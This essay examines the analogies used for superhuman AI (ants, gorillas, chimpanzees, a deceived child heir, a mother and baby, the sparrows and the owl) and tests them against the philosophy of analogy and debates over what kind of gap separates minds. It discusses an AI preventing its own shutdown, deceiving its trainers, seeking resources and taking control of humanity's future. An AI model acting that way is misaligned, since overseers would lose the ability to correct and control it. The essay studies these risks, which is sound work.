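# What comparisons with ants, apes and children assume about superhuman AI

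## The analogies, and how to test an argument from analogy

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter. This definition follows the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave authority to an idea that many people had regarded as science fiction. Existing systems outperform people at many particular tasks, but none is yet superhuman in this broad sense. How people would fare alongside a superhuman AI depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people want from it.

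Nobody has lived with a superhuman AI, so those who argue about it compare it to more familiar cases. They say that it will stand to people as people stand to ants, gorillas or chimpanzees, or as an adult stands to a small child. Logicians call the familiar case (people and ants, for example) the source, and the case it is meant to clarify (AI and people) the target. Several of these comparisons imply that the weaker side will be ruined, but at least one implies that the stronger side will care for the weaker as a mother cares for her child.

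### From Butler to Hinton

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals ever had and would in time succeed humanity as the dominant kind of being. People would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to need their domesticated humans and so treat them rather well, but he still ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine.

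Alan Turing returned to the subject in a 1951 radio talk. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, quotes him as saying that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought animals into the modern debate. In his 1993 paper "The Coming Technological Singularity", he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His main conclusion was that people living before such a machine could not foresee the world after it, which would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

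The best-known version of the ant analogy comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who took questions on Reddit in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher asked how to handle students who expected evil robots, and Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He asked the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the region to be flooded. The reader has nothing against ants but floods the anthill anyway. Hawking wanted people to work on giving AI goals that match their own. In another answer, he warned of machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

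Sam Harris also used ants in his June 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* People sometimes take care to step over ants on the sidewalk, he said, but when someone wants to put up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a film that *The Guardian* released in November 2023. He said people love animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He thought truly autonomous AI would by default relate to people in the same way. Hawking's dam builder bears the ants no malice, Harris's pedestrian spares them when it takes little effort, and Sutskever's road builder is fond of the animals in the way, but the outcome for the animals is the same in all three comparisons.

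The comparisons with apes are about control rather than accidental harm. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas 2015) reports that Bostrom, in a TED talk that year, placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and a great physicist on a single scale and predicted that AI would rush past the human part of it. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes his answer to the common reply that people could always switch off a dangerous machine: "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity"? He said they had reasons to, but humans foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than humans are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy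 among machines much more intelligent than themselves. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. AI Impacts groups both comparisons under the second-species argument, which holds that people control other species through intelligence, so more intelligent AI could come to control people.

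Comparisons with children are more recent. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021) asks readers to imagine being an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire an adult to run everything but cannot tell the honest candidates from the flatterers and schemers. The child stands for the people who train an AI, and the analogy is about deception.

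At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a mother and her baby the only model available of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He urged companies to build something like maternal instinct into their AI systems (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Four months earlier, he had compared AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless very sure that it won't be dangerous as an adult. AI is the infant in the tiger comparison, but in the maternal one people are the infants and AI looks after them.

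The conclusions drawn from these analogies fall into five groups: harm through indifference, loss of control, incomprehension, deception and care. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the short version of the analogy leaves out.

| Comparison | Conclusion | Premise the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ants in the way of a dam or a building; animals in the way of a highway | An AI could destroy people without any hostility | The AI's goals collide with human needs and give human lives too little weight |
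| Gorillas and humans | People could lose control of their own future | Intelligence is what put humans in charge of gorillas, and it would work the same way for AI |
| Chimpanzees and the off switch | People could not simply turn the AI off | The AI has a reason to prevent it and sees the attempt coming |
| Snails, rabbits and humans | People could not understand or predict the AI | The gap is too wide for explanation to cross |
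| A child hiring a chief executive | Training could produce a deceptive AI without anyone noticing | People can judge the AI only by conduct that it is able to fake |
| A mother and her baby | A more intelligent AI could protect people and give way to them | Builders can create a drive that does the work of maternal care |

### What makes an argument from analogy good

An argument from analogy has this form: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or a similar one. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that good and bad arguments share this form and that nobody has found a rule for telling them apart by form alone.

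In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an argument from analogy as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show similarities and differences between the two cases, and each column shows the connections within one case, such as causes and their effects. Philosophers sort the rows using terms from the economist and probability theorist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source whose counterparts in the target are not yet known, and the argument's conclusion is always about one of these counterparts.

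Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets fits the table. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, so Mars may too. For the gorilla problem, the positive analogy would include that one party brought the other into existence and that the newcomer is expected to be more intelligent. The negative analogy would include that the gorilla's ancestors produced humans by accident over millions of years, while engineers build AI on purpose and can alter it as they go. The open row is whether the older party loses control.

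Counting the rows that match is not enough to test an argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill came close to recommending it when he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein produced a counterexample in which a perfect match of structure lends no support at all. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same structure as "is congruent with" among line segments, since both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. This matters here because the comparisons with animals are purely structural. No one thinks that an AI resembles a human or that a human resembles an ant. Only the relation "much more intelligent than" is supposed to match.

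A closer structural match may even weaken an argument from analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and the astrobiologist Christopher McKay argued from this that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than the young Mars was, so it matches Antarctica more closely, yet the young Mars is the more likely home for life because cold makes life less likely. To judge an analogy, one has to know whether each shared feature makes the conclusion more or less likely.

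Hesse required that the properties of the source, the familiar case in an analogy, be causally connected, and that no known difference between the source and the target remove a property on which those connections depend. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and the model worked well until they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Her causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other respects. He had only a list of correlations, with no causal theory, and he rightly called for an experiment to test the prediction.

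Bartha's 2010 account keeps only what is sound in Hesse's. He asks for a clear link, within the source, between the shared features and the outcome. The link may be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. He also asks for some reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, which means that no known difference breaks it. In his example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. To test this, one lists the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and checks whether any of them fails in three dimensions. Differences that play no part in the proof do not count against the conclusion.

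A critic can test a comparison with animals by asking why the weaker party in the source died, and then looking for that cause in the target. Ants have six legs and AI has none, but that difference is irrelevant. So is the fact that ants are alive and AI runs on chips, unless being alive helps explain why the ants drown.

A stricter standard comes from computer science. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, wanted a method by which a program would draw conclusions by analogy only when it should. Their answer was the determination rule, a piece of background knowledge to the effect that certain variables fix the value of another. In symbols,

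Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ),

where Q is the feature in question and the P's are everything it depends on. If the source and the target agree on every P, they must agree on Q, and the argument becomes a valid deduction. Used cars show how it works. Suppose that year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a given buyer will pay. Then two cars alike in all six respects will fetch the same price, and anyone who knows the price of one knows the price of the other. The rule by itself does not reveal the price, so the source still does real work. A plain generalization ("all such cars cost $9,000") would have made the first car superfluous.

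Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, later named the gorilla problem. The paper sets a hard test for his gorilla comparison, which would need a rule stating what determines which of two species controls the other's future. If relative intelligence is the only variable, and AI exceeds people in it as people exceed gorillas, then AI would control people's future. If the rule includes other variables, the relation between people and AI must match the relation between gorillas and people on those too.

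Few arguments outside mathematics could pass this test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. He had no list of everything that determines a drug's action, and if he had, animal testing would have been pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that establishing a determination rule is at least as difficult as justifying the original analogy. Trying to write such a rule for ants or gorillas still helps expose assumptions, because it requires naming the variables.

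### Evidence, illustration and proof of possibility

How much of this an analogy must satisfy depends on its purpose. It has the least to satisfy when it is used to refute a claim that something cannot happen. One of Hawking's questioners suggested that no creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking answered that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. This disproves the general claim about descendants, because one counterexample is enough. Harris argues in the same way that matter can think flexibly across many fields, because brains are made of atoms and do so.

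Bostrom's chimpanzees are partly a counterexample of this type. They refute the claim that a weaker party can always stop a stronger one, but not the narrower claim that it can do so when it built the stronger party and fitted it with an off switch, since chimpanzees didn't build humans or fit them with one. Hinton's baby is a counterexample for the other side. If a baby does control its mother, the more intelligent party does not always rule. None of these cases shows how likely humans are to keep control of a superhuman AI.

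A somewhat more ambitious use of analogy is to show that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin described his comparison between the breeder's selection and nature's this way. He wrote that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that the real support came afterwards, from the large number of facts the hypothesis explained. Someone who uses the gorilla problem this way claims only that loss of control is a serious possibility and that people should study it, and the comparison is strong enough to support that claim.

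Many writers claim even less for their analogies. Cotra says that her heir is not a perfect analogy and is meant to convey some intuitions. Her main argument comes later in the essay and concerns how training selects among possible models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, calls the second-species argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a story that prompts a judgement without proving it. Showing where an illustration fails as an analogy does not refute an argument that doesn't depend on it.

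However, even an illustration can affect what people look for. In the nineteenth century, some physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks, so they looked for musical harmonics in the light that atoms gave off. The picture was wrong, and nobody could explain the patterns in the light until quantum theory. Similarly, readers who have the anthill in mind will tend to ask what an AI might want to build and who lives on the site, while those thinking of the mother will ask about instincts. Both may overlook whatever has no counterpart in their story, such as the many competing companies and governments that would own the machines.

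People who use the comparisons as evidence that a bad outcome is likely have the most to prove. An argument from analogy is weaker when little is known about the case it draws a conclusion about, and stronger when that conclusion is modest. Mill dismissed Reid's argument about the planets because so much about other planets was unknown, while the philosopher Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because it concluded so little. People know far more about present AI systems than Mill knew about Mars, but they know much less about superhuman ones, so it is easier to defend the claim that a bad outcome could happen than the claim that it will.

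According to textbooks, several analogies with the same conclusion also support it better than one. But the comparisons with ants, snails, gorillas, chimpanzees and roadside wildlife are not five independent analogies, because humans are the stronger party in all of them. They all show how one species, with one evolutionary history, treats others. If something peculiar to humans explains that treatment, such as an inherited appetite for land and meat, it is present in every example, so comparing the examples can't reveal it. Philosophers sometimes accept a generalization from a single case, as when an experimenter controls the materials and knows the background conditions well, but human history is not that kind of experiment. Independent evidence would have to come from pairs of species that don't include humans.

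### A worked example: the sparrows and the owl

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable that leaves humans out. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be if an owl helped them, looked after the old and the young, and kept watch for the neighbourhood cat. An elder proposes that they search for an abandoned owlet or an egg. One anxious sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait. Most of the flock flies off to search. The two or three who stay behind find taming difficult to work out, largely because they have no owl to practise on, and they worry that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom says that nobody knows how the story ends.

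The sparrows stand for people, the egg for an AI under development, and taming for alignment. The cases are similar in that the weaker party seeks out the stronger one because it would be useful, acquires it while it is still manageable, and puts more effort into getting it than into controlling it. They differ in that owls eat small birds, and an owl's nature is settled before the sparrows find the egg, whereas training shapes an AI's dispositions.

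That last difference defeats the reading of the fable in which a much more powerful creature will turn on its keepers. Bartha's test requires a link between power and harm within the source, and here the link is diet. An equally clever and powerful bird that lived on fruit would be no threat. The owl and the AI share superior power, but the harm comes from the owl's appetite for prey, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine. A defender can supply another link, as Hawking did, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that survives and controls resources, so a very intelligent AI would probably seek both. This may be correct, but it is an argument about goals in general, and the comparison with owls does not support it.

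The fable works much better if its conclusion is that one should learn to control a powerful thing before acquiring it. In the story, this follows because an owlet becomes an owl, after which the sparrows cannot correct their mistake. The owl's diet explains why a mistake would be dangerous for sparrows, but the advice applies to any creature that might do serious harm and that outgrows its keepers. The analogy with AI could fail because the sparrows have no half-grown owls to practise on, whereas AI developers have a long series of weaker systems. Cotra reports that people who disagree about the risk disagree about how much useful practice is possible, a question the fable raises but cannot settle. Optimists expect plenty of chances to practise on nearby problems and scale up what works, while pessimists expect few chances to practise on the hardest problems, such as deliberate deception.

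Critics can also accept the method but dispute the choice of species. Most relations between unequal species do not end in slaughter. Some are mutualistic, meaning that each side gains. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone even though they would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves catch rodents more easily among the monkeys and keep other predators away in return. People keep bees alive because bees pollinate crops. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because moving away is easier than exterminating the other side. Most species ignore each other, as people ignore plankton. These critics argue that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so ability alone gives no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes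 than we see in nature.

The objection is right that sparrows and owls are a hand-picked pair, but its own statistics are no sounder. There is no agreed way to count relations between species, and one can make the share of peaceful ones as large as one likes by adding creatures that never meet. The pairs relevant to AI are those in which both sides need the same land, energy or materials. Indifference is also a poor example of a safe outcome, because the ants in Hawking's analogy are killed by people who are indifferent to them. Greater ability may make every option easier, but not necessarily to the same degree, and the human record suggests that it does not. The mix of outcomes changed as human power grew, and Russell mentions the species that people have already wiped out.

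The objection does refute the simplest determination rule, that relative intelligence fixes the outcome. Honeybees and the insects of a felled rainforest are about equally far below people in intelligence, yet people house the bees and burn the forest. In Davies and Russell's terms, the two cases agree on P, relative intelligence, but differ on Q, the outcome, so the rule has left something out. The missing variables must include whether the two sides need the same things, what the weaker side can offer the stronger, whether they can strike a bargain over it, and what the stronger side cares about. For AI, another is who shaped what it cares about. Intelligence itself may have to be split into several variables, because people differ from bees, and from gorillas, in more than one ability.

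## What kind of gap: more of the same ability, or a threshold crossed

Someone who says that AI will be to people what people are to chimpanzees may picture the gap in mental ability in either of two ways. They may see it as a distance along a single scale, like a difference in height, or as a threshold that only one side has crossed, like learning to read.

Whether people could understand a superhuman AI depends partly on what kind of gap separates people from chimpanzees. If the gap is a difference of degree, minds could be arbitrarily far above ours, and people would be as limited next to a sufficiently advanced AI as chimpanzees are next to people. If people have instead crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, an AI might beat people at every task while a patient person could still eventually follow everything it did, unless there are further thresholds that only the AI has crossed.

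### The single scale

The scale in Bostrom's TED talk, which runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and a village idiot to a great physicist, is sometimes given numbers. Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* gives a version in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI might score many hundreds of points more. Only 10 points separate the village idiot from Einstein on this scale, so an improving AI would pass through the human range quickly. The gap between Einstein and the AI could also be several times the gap between the chimpanzee and Einstein, in which case the comparison with chimpanzees would understate the AI's lead.

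In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that the linear model, which treats intelligence as a single quantity, is wrong. They find this model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, equals the combined intellect of humanity and then far exceeds it. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the same model, since exponential growth has to be growth in some quantity.

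They object that no such quantity exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. One could sort tasks into types, weight them and compute a score, but equally reasonable weights could give a very different ranking. Using human performance as the standard still involves choosing weights, only less visibly. People are good at learning languages, but they cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. IQ tests do not help either. Skill at such puzzles may go together with other skills in people, but that correlation is within one species. If a language model scores above the human average, we can conclude only that it is good at IQ tests.

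Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Programs that label images, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Critics concluded that the programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof of low intelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend, warns against waiting for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superintelligence, because AI with such uneven abilities may never become humanlike.

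Even the ranking of people above chimpanzees may have exceptions. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested chimpanzees and university students on a memory task. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touch screen, and white squares soon covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for about two thirds of a second, the students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu did about equally well. At about a fifth of a second, too short for the eyes to search the screen, the students' accuracy fell by roughly half, while Ayumu's hardly changed.

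Vinding states as a fact that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because Ayumu had practised the task at length and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people matched his accuracy after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two students clearly beat him after practising. His advantage over the original students probably came from training. Even if chimpanzees were better at this one task, few people would change their minds about which species is more intelligent.

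That suggests a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. An AI's abilities can be uneven and still exceed ours in everything that matters. Let aᵢ be the AI's ability at task i, bᵢ a person's ability at the same task, and wᵢ the weight that someone gives the task. If aᵢ > bᵢ for every task, then

Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢbᵢ

for any positive weights at all. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when each side is better at something. The usual definition of superhuman AI therefore doesn't require a single scale, only a comparison task by task and some agreement about which tasks matter.

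Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will get that far. They predict that as long as machines work differently from brains, people will keep some strengths, such as interpreting everyday scenes and using their hands. This engineering forecast is separate from their argument about scales. The list of human strengths has become shorter since they made the forecast in February 2026. After an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, the mathematician Kit Yates wrote that AI had overtaken people in arguably their most difficult mental work (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

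The strengths humans keep may not protect them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer describes an AI that is vastly better than people in a few respects, such as speed, scale or engineering, and worse in others. It might be unable to produce a truly new scientific theory, or even to keep itself running for more than a year, and still release an organism that kills everyone. He finds this more realistic than AI ending up only slightly ahead of us.

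The criticism of the linear model does defeat one common claim, that AI will be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The claim compares two distances, so it needs a common unit. If AI were better than people at every task, and people better than chimpanzees, we could rank the three minds but not tell how far apart they are.

### What a chess rating can measure

Chess has a unit of this kind, and Vinding uses it to test the idea that the human range is narrow. The Elo system gives every player a rating, and only the differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, is

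E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player rated 700 Elo points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^1.75) = 1/57.2, or about 1.7%. Over a hundred games, that could mean three or four draws and no wins.

Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 and an expert at 2,000 to 2,199. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding also cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would have a rating of around 3,600. The formula then gives these expected scores, taking 2,100 for the expert:

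| Weaker side | Stronger side | Gap in points | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen at his peak (2,882) | 2,582 | About 1 in 2.9 million |
| Expert (2,100) | Carlsen at his peak (2,882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen at his peak (2,882) | Best possible machine (3,600) | 718 | 1.6% |

In chess, the distance from a beginner to the champion is large and the distance from the champion to the best possible player is small, the opposite of what we should expect from Bostrom's scale. Vinding adds that computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, until 1997, after a millionfold increase in computing power.

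Vinding's figure for the best possible machine is too low. By 2025 CCRL, a volunteer group that plays chess programs against each other, had rated the program Stockfish slightly above 3,600, and Stockfish does not play perfectly. Ratings earned mainly against other programs are only loosely comparable with Carlsen's, but Vinding's point doesn't depend on the exact figure. If perfect play were rated 4,000, Carlsen would be 1,118 points below it, less than half his lead over a beginner.

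A bigger problem is that chess limits how much greater skill can improve a player's results. With best play on both sides the game is almost certainly a draw, and the top programs draw with each other so often that organisers make them start from positions that favour one side. A player who almost never makes a losing mistake has little to gain from becoming more intelligent. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since a bright ten-year-old can draw every game against any opponent. The small gap above Carlsen may therefore reflect the limits of chess more than any limit on minds, and tasks such as running a company or designing a drug have no known comparable limit.

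Chess refutes the claim that human ability always occupies a narrow band, but it doesn't show that the band is wide in general. Computers took forty years to cross the human range in chess, and that time partly reflects how fast engineers improved computers. In mathematics, AI moved through the top of the range much faster. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount that AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for current AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050 (Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*).

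A gap of 700 points is also large enough that Carlsen would have almost no chance in a match against Stockfish, even though he knows the rules and the program's goal and could work out afterwards why most of its moves were good. Understanding an opponent is therefore not enough to match it, and the arguments for a threshold are mainly about understanding.

### Steps that happen only once

Vinding mainly argues that two differences between people and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one, which nobody can take again. People have a symbolic language in which they can state and develop theories, and chimpanzees have none. People also improve on the tools of earlier generations, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones but do not improve on them. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could improve the predictions only slightly.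 Biologists have worked out the basic history of life, which can also happen only once. People went from using only the energy in their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and an AI that harvested more would be doing more of what people already do.

He places the step late. Early humans presumably could have learned physics but had nobody to teach them. The threshold he describes therefore lies in culture as much as in the brain, although how far cumulative culture explains human power over other animals is a separate question.

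The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a similar argument against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly, and they can learn about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Hanson concludes that people can understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including some far more capable than their own.

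Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, applies this to an extreme case, a computer built around a star and using all its energy. People already have knowledge about such a machine of a kind no chimpanzee has about people. Physics limits how much the machine could compute and how quickly it could exchange signals with others like it. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that the programs inside it would compete for its finite resources.

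Hanson and Naam are right about the goldfish, but the knowledge they describe is general. The laws of thermodynamics limit what a car's engine can do, but they don't determine where the driver will go. Similarly, people may know what no AI could ever do and still be unable to tell what a particular AI will do next week, or why. Hanson claims only that people can grasp the general nature of other minds. Those who fear an incomprehensible AI often worry about its particular plans, which a person could fail to follow even while understanding what kind of thing made them.

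Vinding's argument also has a gap, because a step that cannot be repeated is not necessarily the last one. When animals first evolved the ability to learn, an observer could have said correctly that going from no learning to learning happens only once, but language still came later. Vinding's examples all concern things that people already know how to do. If there is another threshold, it involves something that people cannot do at all and may have no word for, as chimpanzees have no word for physics. He can fairly answer that nobody has given a reason to believe in such a threshold, but the lack of evidence counts for less if people might be unable to recognise that evidence.

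### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there are no more thresholds above the human level. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he holds that people are universal explainers, minds that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In his view, an AI able to create explanations would be one too, so the gap between it and people could not be like the gap between people and ants. He explained his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *David Deutsch*).

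Half of Deutsch's argument is about hardware. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He says the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits people only in speed and memory. People can increase both, because any technology that makes a machine faster than the brain can also speed up a person's thinking.

The other half concerns concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that people may be unable to understand something that extraterrestrials can, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. He adds that more memory would not help, because the aliens' brains would be specialised for those ideas. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain is still a device that takes in signals and sends out others, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and give the missing ability to anyone connected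 to it.

Deutsch admits that no experiment could refute his view. He defends it by arguing that anyone who calls something impossible to understand must explain why, and that without an explanation the same claim could be made about anything. Even a proven limit need not prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that no procedure could evaluate, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but would still understand the law.

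Patel objected that people already differ too much for this to be right. He said that between 21 and 24 percent of American adults in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they might first have to learn much of a culture and would have to want to. He compared them to relatives of his who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch thought that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the similarity. He offered no evidence for this, and it is the weakest part of his case. But his main claim is about what people could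 understand in principle, and it could be true even if people are born with large differences in how quickly they learn.

The words "in principle" are a bigger problem, because a computer is fully universal only if its memory is unlimited, and neither a brain nor an AI has unlimited memory. No person could understand a fact whose shortest explanation takes longer than a lifetime to read. Pencil and paper extend memory, but they don't always extend understanding. With a large enough notebook, a person could correctly carry out a calculation of a billion steps without knowing why the answer is what it is. People have to hold the main parts of an argument in mind together to understand it, and they can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a limit on memory could act as a limit on concepts.

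Deutsch's remedy for all such limits is to add hardware to the person, which makes universality much less reassuring for people who keep the brains they have. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If a mind counts as universal because of what it could understand after enough rebuilding, then chimpanzees count too, and universality no longer distinguishes us from them. Deutsch can reply that people acquire new ideas by learning, without surgery, and that apes cannot learn explanations. This is a real threshold, but it leaves open whether an unmodified person could learn to understand everything an AI might.

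In his chapter, Conitzer imagines people trying to serve the wishes of ants, and he assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are. He accepts that language, culture and help from AI could take people much further than they have come, but he doubts that this would let them keep up with a superintelligence. They could keep up only if nothing important were fundamentally beyond human understanding, and he sees no grounds for confidence in that. Because humans appeared so recently, he finds it implausible that they are already near the limit of what minds like theirs can be. He also points out that people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics, a century after its discovery.

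Quantum physics is a less clear example than it seems. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but don't agree on what the theory says is going on. Deutsch holds that it describes many parallel worlds, and he told Patel that this is the only explanation not immediately open to refutation. He and Conitzer therefore disagree partly about what counts as understanding. If it means having a theory and being able to reason with it, people have gone well beyond what their senses prepared them for, but they may already have reached a limit if it means finding the theory natural.

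### Can mathematicians follow AI's proofs?

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced proofs of several major theorems that people had been unable to prove, so mathematicians had to try to learn from a system that had outdone them. They had the most success with matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent can be as low as 9/4, or 2.25.

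Other researchers soon reproved and extended the result, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Rafael Pass found an independent proof. OpenAI's proof had covered only the complex numbers, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also proved that this kind of argument can never give an exponent below 9/4. By October 27 the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written an exposition with an explicit algorithm (Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*). Finding another proof and proving the limits of the method take much more insight than checking a proof line by line, so these researchers had understood the AI's idea within weeks.

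On November 24 OpenAI released a proof of the other half, that no method can do better than 9/4. It is 111 pages long and relies on companion papers. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and shows that one could then use it to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a proven minimum. Maier could describe this outline within a week, although no specialist had yet published an assessment. Two outside mathematicians then understood the proof well enough to see an important result that OpenAI had missed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that they noticed one step settled an open question from the 1970s about how large a circuit must be to check whether all the items in a list are different.

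The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

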